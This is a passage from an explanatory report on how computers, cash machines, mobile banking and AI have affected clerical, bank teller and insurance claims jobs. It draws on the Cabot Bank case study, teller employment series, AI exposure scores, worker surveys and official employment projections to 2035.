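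The shares in the 1963 survey imply that the industry had roughly 460,000 clerical workers in 1964. In 1978 they still made up nearly half of the industry, or somewhat under 600,000 people. The two sets of categories may not match exactly, but a fall in clerical employment looks unlikely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected the clerical share to decline by 1985. Its later study, *Technology and its impact on employment* (1990), covered only life and health insurers, a narrower group than the original forecast covered.

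Demand explains much of the growth. The number of life insurance policies rose by 38 per cent between 1960 and 1977, and health insurers more than doubled their staff between 1966 and 1978 as employers added medical cover to pay packages. Labour savings within companies could still be large, and one property insurer needed a third fewer people to issue policies after it computerised the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics again found no significant layoffs, although some insurers stopped hiring clerks for long periods so that they could reassign the ones they had.

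Office work in the wider economy followed a similar course. In *Technological change and employment*, a review of the bureau's research, Mark (1987) reported that American clerical employment rose by 40 per cent between 1972 and 1986, faster than employment as a whole. The comparison is approximate because the government reclassified occupations in 1983. Mark gave three reasons for the growth: paperwork increased, computers made it affordable to produce reports that managers had previously done without, and firms needed people to run the computers.

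The bureau was still too pessimistic about clerks in its projections for 1995, because it assumed that the rapid spread of office computers would limit their numbers. Veneri (1997) found in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections* that many clerical occupations did grow slowly or shrink, but several large ones grew faster than the bureau expected.

The job losses that pessimists predicted did come, but decades after the first predictions. Mark pointed out that in 1980, after 25 years of rapid growth in computers, the United States still had more hand bookkeepers than workers in all the computer occupations combined. That was reassuring in 1987, but the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell by almost a third between 1980 and 2018, according to Autor and Thompson.

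### One bank, two departments

Surveys like these cannot show how managers divided up the remaining work. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) examined this in two departments of "Cabot Bank", their name for one of the 20 largest American banks. Over 15 months from April 1998, they held 25 interviews with staff ranging from hourly clerks to managers, watched about ten hours of work in each department, and got records of output and pay from managers. Staff who had been there for decades confirmed that the work had barely changed before the bank installed its new equipment, which made the equipment's effects easier to isolate.

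Most of the figures are in a shorter account by the same researchers, the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002). In 1994 the bank introduced cameras that photographed each check and software that read the amount written on it. Any authorised employee could then see a check on screen without finding the paper. The downstairs department handled ordinary deposits, and the upstairs department dealt with the roughly 3 per cent of checks with problems.

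Downstairs, a single proof machine operator had done most of the job. The operator removed the staples from a bundle of checks, turned the checks to face the same way, typed in each amount and made sure the total matched the customer's deposit slip. If it did not, the operator tracked down the error.

The new system split this work among several people. Preparers removed staples and straightened checks. The software then read the amounts on the checks. It succeeded with about 57 per cent of them in 1999, and high-speed keyers typed in the rest, passing the hardest cases to slower keyers who compared the figures with the amount written in words. Image balancers found and corrected the errors in deposits that did not add up.

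Pay became more unequal as the bank divided the work into separate jobs. Preparers earned $9.51 an hour, about 5 per cent less than proof machine operators had earned. Image balancers earned $11, about 10 per cent more than the operators had, and the best keyers made $13.50, including a bonus for speed and accuracy, which the computer could now monitor. Most proof machine operators managed to become image balancers after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of support.

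The number of workers per million checks fell from 67 to 53, or 21 per cent, so a bank would need 26 per cent more checks to keep everyone employed. Cabot's daily volume grew far more than that, from 1 million checks in 1988 to 2.8 million in 1998, and the bank laid nobody off.

But the bank had grown mostly by buying smaller banks, whose own clerks had presumably been processing many of those checks already. Acquisitions move checks between back offices without increasing the number people write. At Cabot, it looks as if growing demand protected jobs, but across American banking the same number of checks needed fewer people. The Boston Fed account does not cover what happened to the clerks at the banks Cabot bought.

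### Fewer people in better jobs

The upstairs department had separate groups of clerks for overdrafts, stop-payment orders, checks on closed accounts, and large checks whose signatures had to be verified. Someone who noticed a doubtful signature filled in a form and passed it on, and a check could go through three or four levels before it reached a person who could make a decision. Staff turnover was 30 per cent a year.

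This arrangement caused mistakes as well as delay. A customer who was short of money might write several checks and then ask the bank to stop them. One clerk would see the stop order, another the overdraft and perhaps a third the signature, and each had to find the same piece of paper. The bank could charge the customer twice, and no single employee had the information to correct the error.

Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the work. The clerks wanted to divide it by customer account, so that one person handled every problem on an account. The bank agreed and gave each clerk 80 hours of training, half of it on the job. It began the change before the cameras were ready. To the managers' surprise, the department then needed 530 people instead of 650 to deal with 65,000 problem checks a day. A year after imaging arrived, it had 470.

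That is a fall of 28 per cent, or 180 jobs. On the same workload, each clerk now resolved about 138 problem checks a day instead of 100. Faster handling does not lead customers to write more bad checks, so there was no extra demand to absorb the people the bank no longer needed. Cabot kept 72 of every 100 clerks, close to the 68 of 100 adjusters that the invented claims department in the previous section kept when demand did not respond at all.

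Of the 180 jobs' worth of labour saved, reorganising the work accounted for 120 and imaging for 60, so the researchers attribute two-thirds of the savings to reorganisation and one-third to imaging. That split is based on timing and may understate the technology's effect. The bank could have reorganised years earlier but was busy absorbing its acquisitions, and the Boston Fed account suggests that managers may have thought the change worthwhile only because they knew imaging was coming. The same problem will arise with AI. If a bank rearranges a department to prepare for an AI system and cuts staff before the system works, a study that dates the effect from installation will miss most of it.

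The remaining jobs improved. Clerks handled a wider range of problems, and most moved up a pay grade after training. The share of staff whom the bank classed as working independently, showing initiative or supervising others rose from 20 to 35 per cent. The vice-president in charge achieved his goal of "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs".

It is less clear that they were better paid. The average hourly wage for lower-level staff rose by 27 per cent, from $10.64 in 1988 to $13.50 in 1998, but it is unclear from the Boston Fed account whether these figures are adjusted for inflation. If they are not, real pay fell by about 8 per cent, since American consumer prices rose by about 38 per cent over the decade. In either case, the new system cannot explain the whole change, because the comparison starts six years before imaging was introduced.

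### How much the managers decided

The two departments shared a building and a vice-president and received the same technology in the same year, but one ended up with narrower jobs and the other with broader ones. Autor and colleagues conclude that technology determines which tasks a computer takes over, while managers have considerable influence, at least in the short run, over how the remaining tasks are combined into jobs.

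Downstairs, managers followed the equipment vendor's standard plan. Upstairs, the vice-president set out to make the jobs more interesting and believed that clerks who helped design the new system would be more committed to it. A less interested manager could have bought the same cameras and kept the old jobs, as some other banks did.

The managers could not design jobs entirely as they liked, though. The problems on one account are connected, so an upstairs clerk who has seen a stop order can anticipate a mistaken overdraft charge. The tasks downstairs had less in common, since knowing how to remove staples does not help a clerk read a badly written number. Broad jobs therefore made more sense upstairs and might not have worked downstairs, even with well-intentioned managers. Many economists also expect competition to push firms towards the most efficient design eventually. When the study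 ended, it was too early to tell whether broad or narrow jobs were more productive for handling exceptions.

Autor and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the study that regulation also limited the choices. American banks had to return the original paper check to the bank it was drawn on, which kept people employed packing checks for transport. The researchers expected those jobs to disappear if the rules changed, and in 2003 Congress passed a law that let banks exchange images instead.

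Managers had the most freedom over the content of the jobs. They decided the number of jobs separately, and Cabot's managers used the whole saving in the upstairs department to reduce headcount. They could have kept some of those 180 people to answer customers' calls or investigate more suspected fraud, but there is no sign that they considered it. A department can therefore follow every recommendation for good job redesign, including consulting and training its staff, and still cut more than a quarter of its posts.

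### People missing from both studies

With turnover of 30 per cent, a department of 650 loses about 195 people a year, so Cabot could remove 180 posts without dismissing anyone. Staff who wanted to stay probably did well out of the change, but it hurt people who would otherwise have been hired. High-school graduates had held almost all of the lost posts, and the new recruitment process favoured applicants with at least some college education. The bank also hired college graduates for the department for the first time.

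The Bureau of Labor Statistics worried about this same group of missing recruits in 1966, and neither study could follow them. Researchers inside a firm can interview clerks who retrained, but they cannot interview school leavers who never saw the job advertised or learn whether those people found something better elsewhere. Tracking them would require records covering many employers over many years.

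Cabot is also only one bank, and it agreed to let researchers in. Banks that had handled the same change badly may have been less willing to do so. The productivity figures came from Cabot's managers, and the researchers had no independent source to check them against, although workers' recollections of their pay matched the bank's records. The researchers also had no similar bank without imaging for comparison, so it is unclear how much Cabot's staff would have changed anyway.

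The biggest difference between these cases and the present is what the machines could do. Autor and colleagues reasoned that a computer could take over only tasks that a programmer could describe as a series of if-then steps, and that it could not handle a problem nobody had anticipated. Managers arranged the remaining work into jobs. Current AI models learn from examples, so nobody has to write down every step. They can read the handwriting that Cabot's software could not, compare the figures with the words as the slower keyers did, and search an account for a stop order that explains an overdraft. Bank managers today can still choose between broad and narrow jobs, but they may have much less work to divide.

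## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Economists and politicians often mention bank tellers, perhaps because tellers worked at a counter in almost every town, whereas Cabot's clerks never met customers and few people outside the bank knew what had happened to them. Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969. The United States had about 100,000 machines by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015, yet the number of tellers held roughly steady, rising slightly, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

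*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives the most commonly repeated explanation of how cash machines affected bank tellers. The machines took over paying out cash and accepting deposits, so a branch needed fewer staff and cost less to run. In the average urban market, the number of tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Banks that wanted a larger market share responded by opening branches, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The work that machines could not do also became more valuable. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable products.

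Suppose a city had 100 branches in 1988 with 20 tellers each, or 2,000 tellers. In 2004 it would have had 143 branches with 13 tellers each, or 1,859 tellers, 7 per cent fewer. With no new branches it would have had only 1,300. Branch growth therefore replaced about four-fifths of the lost jobs, and banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches, rather than 43 per cent, to replace them all. These numbers fit Bessen's claim, which is only that teller jobs did not disappear. For cash machines to have created teller jobs, there would have to be some other source of growth.

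### What the 20 and the 13 counted

Bessen's figures may count all branch employees, not just tellers. In *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, Hannan and Hanweck (2008) estimated from census data that the average urban branch of a commercial bank had about 20 employees in 1988, 16 in 1994 and a little over 13 in 2004, including managers and loan officers. These numbers and years match Bessen's.

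The national totals suggest that "employees" is the right label. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* counted 552,860 tellers in the United States. Banks and savings institutions had 89,814 offices that June, according to the FDIC (2004), which insures American bank deposits. That is about six tellers per office, and the true average was lower because some tellers worked for credit unions, whose offices the FDIC does not count.

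The fall from 20 to 13 does not show how many tellers the machines replaced. It may have been far fewer than a third of them. Hannan and Hanweck found that the total number of offices, including those of savings associations, rose by only 12 per cent between 1988 and 2006. If the number of tellers stayed level, the average office lost only about a tenth of its tellers, and most of the people who left the branches were not tellers.

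The timing is also a problem for Bessen's account, which fits best if one compares 1988 with 2004 and ignores the years between. More than half of the fall in branch staff happened by 1994, but Bessen dates the rapid spread of cash machines from the mid-1990s. Economists at that time were trying to explain why banks had cut staff. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, blamed a combination of technology and mergers. The Cleveland Fed's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) reported that bank employment had dropped considerably in a decade of strong growth for the industry.

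### Why banks opened more branches

If Bessen is right that banks opened more branches because each one became cheaper to run, the teller case is an example of elastic demand protecting jobs. But several other things changed in the same years, and each would support a different conclusion.

Deregulation is the most important other explanation for the growth in bank branches. Many states had limited where banks could open branches, and they relaxed those rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Bessen has said that this was part of the reason for the growth, as quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. Hannan and Hanweck followed more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004 and found that allowing statewide branching was associated with about 10 per cent more branches in urban markets and 5 per cent more in rural ones. In Illinois, which had been very restrictive,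 the number of banking offices grew by about 66 per cent between 1994 and 2006. To the extent that deregulation caused the growth, tellers benefited from a legal change that happened to come as cash machines arrived, and claims adjusters face no similar legal limit that could be lifted.

Some of the growth reflected only a change of owner. Commercial banks increased their branches by 39 per cent between 1988 and 2006, but many of the new ones replaced branches of savings associations. The jobs in them often existed already, as they did at the smaller banks that Cabot bought.

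The American population also grew by 21 per cent between 1988 and 2005, and real disposable income grew by nearly 66 per cent. Across the urban markets Hannan and Hanweck studied, a 10 per cent larger population was associated with 7 per cent more branches, and 10 per cent higher income per person with 6 per cent more. Applied nationally, those estimates predict about 38 per cent more branches from population and income growth alone, about three times the actual increase of 12 per cent. The calculation is rough, because a relationship found by comparing growing and stagnant cities may not hold for a whole country, but it suggests that the growth in branches can be explained without cash machines.

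One result does support Bessen. The markets where branches multiplied fastest were also the ones where the average branch lost the most staff, as expected if smaller staffs made new branches worthwhile. Hannan and Hanweck do not claim that one caused the other, and they point out that new branches may have been smaller, such as the counters banks opened in supermarkets.

Cash machines probably made small branches affordable, while laws, incomes and competition determined how many branches banks wanted. Competition for market share cannot add branches indefinitely, because a branch that takes customers from a rival does not increase the total amount of banking. By 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics thought that some areas already had "an abundance of banks".

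### Counting tellers and branches

The number of tellers has fallen substantially since then, but published figures for the decline differ because writers mix two official series. One counts all teller jobs, full-time and part-time, and comes mainly from a survey of employers. The other, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026), comes from a survey of households and covers only tellers who work full time. The table shows the two series separately and adds the FDIC's June count of bank and savings offices. A dash means no comparable figure is given.

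| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers | Bank and savings offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 | – |
| 2004 | 552,860 | 301,000 | 89,814 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 | – |
| 2009 | – | 317,000 | 99,550 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 | – |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 | – |
| 2014 | – | 284,000 | 94,725 |
| 2016 | – | 235,000 | 91,851 |
| 2020 | 423,570 | 225,000 | – |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 | – |
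| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 | more than 76,000 |

Both series in this table peak in 2007 and have fallen by similar proportions since then, 44 per cent for all tellers and 46 per cent for full-time ones. Their headcounts differ widely, and part-time work explains only some of the gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that about 27 per cent of tellers worked part time in 2010, which would leave roughly 409,000 full-timers, against 332,000 in the household survey. Household survey estimates for an occupation this small fluctuate from year to year, so the rise from 163,000 to 183,000 since 2023 may be partly noise.

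Mixing figures for all tellers with figures for full-time tellers can produce misleading comparisons. Lewis (2026), in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. Comparing the 2010 figure with the 183,000 full-time tellers of 2025 would suggest a fall of 70 per cent. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said in an interview that the country has more tellers now than when the cash machine appeared. Counting all tellers, that is narrowly true, though the country's total workforce has roughly doubled since 1970.

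Bessen used a third measure, total hours worked divided by a full-time year. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), he reported that the number of tellers had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000. By 2016 both official series had been below their peaks for nine years.

Official forecasters also failed to predict the decline in teller jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of tellers would grow 13 per cent from 608,000 in 2006 by 2016, citing new branches in grocery stores and shopping malls. In 2012 it forecast growth of only 1 per cent from 2010 to 2020, noting that online and mobile banking would reduce visits. By May 2020 the number of tellers was 24 per cent below its 2010 level. The bureau now expects a further fall by 2035.

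Branch closures account for about half of the decline in teller numbers. Between 2009 and 2025 the number of offices fell by about 24 per cent, while the number of tellers fell by 39 per cent from its 2010 level. The average number of tellers per office fell from roughly 5.6 to 4.5, so the branches that stayed open also had fewer tellers on average.

### Did the phone do it?

Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, accepts Bessen's account up to about 2010 but argues that mobile banking then cut teller jobs. Cash machines did one of a teller's tasks at the branch for 27 cents a transaction, compared with $1.07 for a teller. Customers still came to the branch, so it made sense to keep staff there to sell them loans. Banking apps removed the reason to come. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025, and its chief executive,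 Brian Moynihan, called the iPhone a "game changer" that let customers carry a branch in their pockets.

Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, makes the same argument and says that mobile banking automated "the entire trip to a bank". Branches were the main way of banking for 36 per cent of customers in 2007 and 9 per cent in 2025. Mobile banking first required changes to both phones and the law. Congress made electronic signatures as legally valid as ink ones in 2000. The 2003 law on check images made it possible to deposit a check by photographing it, as Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) explains. That article still presented tellers as a job that had survived automation, although their numbers had peaked more than ten years earlier.

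A reader of Oks's essay objected that online banking came before mobile banking, citing a Pew figure of 44 per cent for its use in 2005. Teller transactions are better evidence for this objection. The average office handled 11,700 a month in 1992 and 6,400 in 2013, a fall of 45 per cent, according to a study cited in Finextra's *Branches hold strong in face of digital onslaught*. Some of that fall came from spreading customers over more offices, but much of the period was over before the iPhone existed. Home computers had taken away many transactions, but the FDIC's *Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking* (2015) found that visiting a teller was still the most common way for American households to reach their accounts in 2013.

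The 2008 financial crisis is another possible explanation for the start of the decline. The FDIC pointed out that branch numbers had usually fallen after financial distress, including the Great Depression and the crisis of the 1980s. Oks rejects this explanation because the number of tellers was roughly the same in 2010 as in 2007. The number of full-time tellers fell by only 3 per cent in those years, but the total number of tellers fell by 8 per cent, before mobile banking could have had much effect. So the crisis, or the cost-cutting that followed it, probably set off the decline.

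The financial crisis cannot explain why the number of bank offices kept falling. Banks closed about 1,000 more offices than they opened each year between 2009 and 2014, while they were still recovering, and about 1,750 more each year between 2016 and 2025. In 2015 the FDIC saw little evidence that electronic banking had much reduced the need for branches. That was a reasonable conclusion when the number of offices had fallen by 4.8 per cent, but the faster closures since then have made it out of date.

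The third objection is that mergers explain the closures. A bank that buys a rival often ends up with two branches on the same street. The FDIC reported for 2019 that offices had closed faster in metropolitan counties, where such overlaps are most likely, though city customers may also have switched to apps sooner. *Did Local Factors Contribute to the Decline in Bank Branches?* (2019) found that local competition had more influence on openings and closings after the crisis than before, and that local population, income and employment had less. But mergers had gone on for years without shrinking the network. In the year to June 2004, the number of insured institutions fell by 194 while the number of offices rose by 1,594. Merged banks later became more willing to close the second branch, and a plausible reason is that customers seldom visited either one.

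Oks is right about the mechanism but gives the iPhone too much credit. Branches had been losing transactions since the early 1990s, the financial crisis gave banks a reason to cut, and the phone let them keep cutting after they had recovered. This evidence is all national trends, which cannot separate the phone's effect from that of everything else that changed after 2007. Comparing places where smartphones spread early with similar places where they spread late would isolate the phone's effect better.

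### What became of the tellers

The relationship work that Bessen described grew, but banks increasingly gave it to people with other job titles. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, a report for the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, describes how banks created "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who are expected to know about lending and to sell. Advertisements for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010, much more steeply than teller employment. Banks mostly reduced the number of tellers by not hiring, as Cabot and the insurers had done.

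Pay for the new universal and relationship banker jobs has fallen from nearly $70,000 a year, when the roles appeared in the early 2010s, to a median of about $52,000 now. It moved closer to tellers' pay as the jobs spread from a few specialists to ordinary branch staff.

Kiernan finds that 64 per cent of tellers are promoted within three years, but many of those promotions are from teller to senior teller, and most raise pay by only about $6,750 a year. Only 4 per cent of tellers move into better-paid occupations such as loan officer. People who change occupation earn about $68,000 on average, but most of the usual destinations require a degree, which 83 per cent of tellers do not have. The figures provide little evidence about people who left banking altogether, or about school leavers who would once have started at the counter.

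Real pay for the remaining tellers has risen somewhat, though not when Bessen's account would predict. Their average hourly wage rose from $9.97 in 2002 to $12.27 in 2011, slightly less than prices. From 2011 to 2023 it rose to $18.68, about 12 per cent more than prices, while more than a third of the jobs disappeared. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern among bookkeepers. Large banks also raised their minimum pay during those years, so the harder work left to tellers may not fully explain the increase.

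### Doing a task or removing the setting

In his 2016 paper, Bessen had already made the distinction that Oks relies on, separating automation from self-service, in which the customer does the work, and from obsolescence, in which nobody wants the work any more. He checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 census. Only elevator operators had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others, such as telegraph operators, disappeared because demand for their service vanished.

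Phones let customers make deposits and transfers themselves, so they no longer needed the counter. By these definitions, that did not automate tellers. It is therefore consistent with Bessen's claim that partial automation seldom destroys an occupation, though tellers can still lose their jobs. A forecast can be right about every task in a job and still miss the job's disappearance if it assumes that customers will keep coming.

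Oks and Schickling both think AI is still at the cash-machine stage. Oks expects little displacement while firms fit AI into jobs designed for people, and much more once they organise themselves entirely around it. Schickling's evidence is that the occupations most exposed to AI had not shrunk by August 2026. Employment figures would have been just as reassuring about tellers in 2007, when there were more of them than ever even though the work at each branch had been shrinking for 15 years.

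A better early sign is how much work still reaches staff. If AI works like the cash machine, adjusters will spend less time on each claim but handle at least as many claims as before. Fewer claims will reach an adjuster if it works like mobile banking. For example, a driver might photograph a dented door, and software might check the policy, book the repair and pay the garage. Insurers could publish the share of claims that no employee handles, and banks could do the same for loan applications and customer calls. Average handling time, which firms often quote, would not show this change because it covers only the cases that still reach a person.

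New firms and new laws would be two other signs. Some of the newer banks never had branches, and the equivalent in insurance would be a company that grew quickly without a claims department. Electronic signatures and check images became legal years before they emptied the branches, so a legal change that let software refuse a claim or approve a mortgage without a human signature would be a sign well before any jobs were lost.

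The comparison with mobile banking may understate what AI could do. Banks with apps still needed staff for problems that customers could not solve alone, such as a disputed payment or a blocked account. An AI agent working for the bank or the customer can take on some of these problems too.

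## Which finance tasks AI can do, and what official projections assume

Forecasters usually start from an exposure score to estimate how much of a job AI could take over. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues devised the most influential one in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), when GPT-4 was new. GPT-4 and human experts on language models separately rated the tasks in the Labor Department's O*NET lists. They judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could cut the time each task takes by at least half. They also separated tasks that a model could speed up alone from tasks that needed extra software built around the model, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains.

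### One job scored line by line

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists eight typical duties for claims adjusters, examiners and investigators. The table rates those duties using the 2023 method. The ratings are illustrative, not Eloundou's own, and they assume a model that handles text well but cannot look at photographs or make phone calls.

| Duty | Could AI halve the time? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
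| Decide whether the policy covers the loss | Yes, alone | Comparing two documents |
| Ask doctors or employers for more information | Yes, alone | Mostly letters to draft |
| Decide how much to pay | Yes, with software | Needs repair prices and past settlements |
| Check for fraud | Yes, with software | Needs a search of other claims |
| Authorise payment | Yes, with software | Needs access to the payment system |
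| Investigate, evaluate and settle the claim | No | Inspections and interviews |
| Talk to lawyers | No | Conversation |
| Negotiate the settlement | No | Conversation |

Eloundou and colleagues turn such ratings into a score in three ways. The strictest counts only tasks that a model can speed up alone, which gives 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 here. The broadest also counts tasks that need software, which gives 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63. The third counts the software tasks at half weight, which gives (2 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.44.

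Other scores for this job vary too. CareerFitter's *Claims Adjuster, Appraiser, Examiner, or Investigator*, a page on a commercial careers site, quotes 0.52 from Eloundou's data, compared with a median of 0.36 across 923 occupations. It also quotes 0.45 from the International Labour Organization. The site itself counts 71 per cent of the job's tasks as replaceable, including physical work that robots might do.

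These numbers count each duty in the table equally, however long it takes, so they are not shares of working time. The halving rule also records only whether AI cuts the time a task takes by at least half. A task that AI shortens by 45 per cent scores zero, and a task that AI does entirely scores the same as one that it halves.

If all eight duties took equal time, a broad score of 0.63 would guarantee a saving of only 31 per cent, because AI only has to halve the time spent on the five exposed duties. That is close to the 32 per cent saving in the invented claims department described earlier. If AI did all five duties unaided, the score would be the same, but 38 of every 100 adjusters would be enough.

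Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues used the same approach in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rater. Using a model makes it easy to score thousands of tasks, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the ratings depend on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Citigroup's 2024 estimate that 54 per cent of banking jobs have high potential for automation is probably the best-known figure for finance. It matches one Accenture published a year earlier, but Accenture's figure was a share of working time in banking. Accenture had sorted official lists of work activities by how much human involvement a language model would still need. Quoting the figure as a share of jobs is misleading, because AI could do 54 per cent of everybody's hours without being able to do anyone's whole job.

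### What staff use AI for

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, so researchers have also studied how people use it. Anthropic and Microsoft each matched usage records from their own AI assistants to O*NET's lists. Anthropic's measure covers work-related use of Claude, including automated requests from other software, and gives extra weight to tasks that users tend to hand over rather than do with Claude's help. Microsoft's measure, based on conversations with Copilot, also accounts for how often the assistant succeeded.

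A weakness of conversation records is that they seldom include the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that OpenAI's researchers classified more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that list this task. An underwriter's request for a chatbot to tidy up a memo would probably count as editing, not underwriting. The measures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft correlate weakly with one another and with survey answers, in every case below 0.4.

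Bick and colleagues ran four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, each of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that person's occupation. Workers ticked the tasks they did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs.

The researchers then compared actual use with the use predicted from Eloundou's broad score. Among bank tellers, actual use was 18 per cent, against a predicted 52 per cent. It was 30 per cent among customer service representatives and 34 per cent among insurance claims and policy clerks, against a predicted 61 per cent for both. Personal financial advisers were among the heaviest users of any occupation, at 80 per cent. The gap was also wide for checking documents for accuracy or compliance, which makes up much of middle- and back-office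 work. Only 8 per cent of the people who did this task used AI for it, against a predicted 28 per cent.

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker computer skills or less incentive to experiment, and that standard procedures, compliance rules and confidential data limit their use of AI. These explanations seem plausible for a bank. But the survey counts only AI use that workers notice, so it would miss an insurer's system that reads claim forms before they reach a clerk. The researchers accept that they may miss AI built into other software and treat their figures as a lower bound.

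An adviser who uses a chatbot is still doing the task, so heavy use among advisers mostly indicates augmentation. Automation can fail to show up in a survey of the people whose work it replaces, so low use among tellers and clerks is weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

Eloundou's broad score explains about half of the difference in AI use between occupations but only 8 per cent of the difference between individual workers. Some workers use AI for nearly everything while their colleagues use it for nothing. The task explains 11 per cent of the variation in who uses AI for it, and the task and the person together explain 44 per cent. Practice seems to be part of the reason. Among current users, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. Some of them may be keener on technology, but if practice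 matters, use will spread within each job even without better models.

### How the government sorted occupations

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five of these measures into a rating for every occupation whose employment it projects. Three of the five are theoretical: Eloundou's, Eisfeldt's and an older one by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who asked online survey respondents whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, measure AI usage.

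The bureau ranked all occupations on each measure, from 0 to 1. It then took the median of each occupation's three theoretical ranks and the average of its two usage ranks. An occupation ranked at 0.60, 0.80 and 0.85 on the theoretical measures and at 0.40 and 0.70 on the usage measures would score 0.80 and 0.55. A clustering algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of scores into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. For the 75 of 831 occupations that lacked at least one measure, the bureau estimated the missing ranks from the other measures and from the occupation's broad group.

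The top category contains 206 occupations, according to the technology news site TechInformed. They include web developers and customer service representatives. About a fifth of customer service representatives work in finance and insurance. The bureau says the categories are not forecasts of employment. It projects that by 2035 customer service jobs will fall by 5 per cent and web development jobs will grow by nearly 4 per cent.

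Because the ratings rank occupations against each other, they would all stay the same if AI became twice as good at every job. They can help a school leaver choose between two careers, but not judge whether AI threatens both.

The five measures are also not fully independent, because Anthropic's measure counts a task only if Eloundou's 2023 ratings marked it as one that AI could speed up. If the raters thought language models couldn't speed up a task, it scores zero, however many people now use Claude for it.

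### Ratings from 2023 and models from 2026

All three theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives some idea of how much has changed since then. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent.

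Insurance claims differ from freelance projects because an adjuster has to assemble the case from several systems and several people, some of whom may be lying, whereas a freelancer gets a brief and a set of files. With a success rate of 41 per cent, someone also has to check which projects succeeded. Even so, a rating made before any of this improvement probably understates exposure for most office work.

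The table of adjusters' duties shows how a rating can go out of date. An AI agent that can already search files, read photographs and use payment software does not need special software built around it. The three duties rated "with software" would then be rated "alone", and the strict score would rise from 0.25 to 0.63 although the job had not changed. Bick and colleagues mention in a footnote that Yin and colleagues (2026) found Eloundou's method gives notably different scores with newer models.

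### Official projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that American employment will grow by 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Office and administrative support, which includes most clerks, is projected to shrink by 4 per cent, or 752,100 jobs, the largest loss of any group. The table gives the outlook for the main finance occupations. The growth bands and most of the figures for openings come from O*NET OnLine's *Finance and Insurance*, and a dash means no figure is given.

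| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 339,200 | −13% | 26,800 |
| Car damage appraisers | 13,500 | −9% | 700 |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 376,100 | −5% | 20,900 |
| Insurance underwriters | 125,600 | −4% | 6,800 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | – | Decline | 17,500 |
| Loan interviewers and clerks | – | Decline | 10,500 |
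| Credit analysts | – | Decline | 3,100 |
| Loan officers | – | Slower than average | 17,100 |
| Personal financial advisers | – | Slower than average | 17,100 |
| Insurance sales agents | – | Average | 43,100 |
| Financial and investment analysts | – | Much faster than average | 24,700 |
| Financial examiners | – | Much faster than average | 4,500 |
| Actuaries | – | Much faster than average | 1,500 |

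AI is only one of the reasons for the declines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* cites online banking, branch closures, video kiosks and cash machines that can issue cards or detect forged notes. Its *Insurance Underwriters* cites automated underwriting software, which insurers were using long before chatbots. For claims adjusters, the bureau does cite AI, along with software that estimates damage from photographs, but says more floods and fires could create some work.

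The growth comes mostly from demand. In its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected firms to hire more actuaries because they were paying more attention to risk, and more financial examiners because they were spending more on compliance. Both occupations are small. A teller who loses a job cannot easily become an actuary, and there are only 1,500 openings for actuaries a year.

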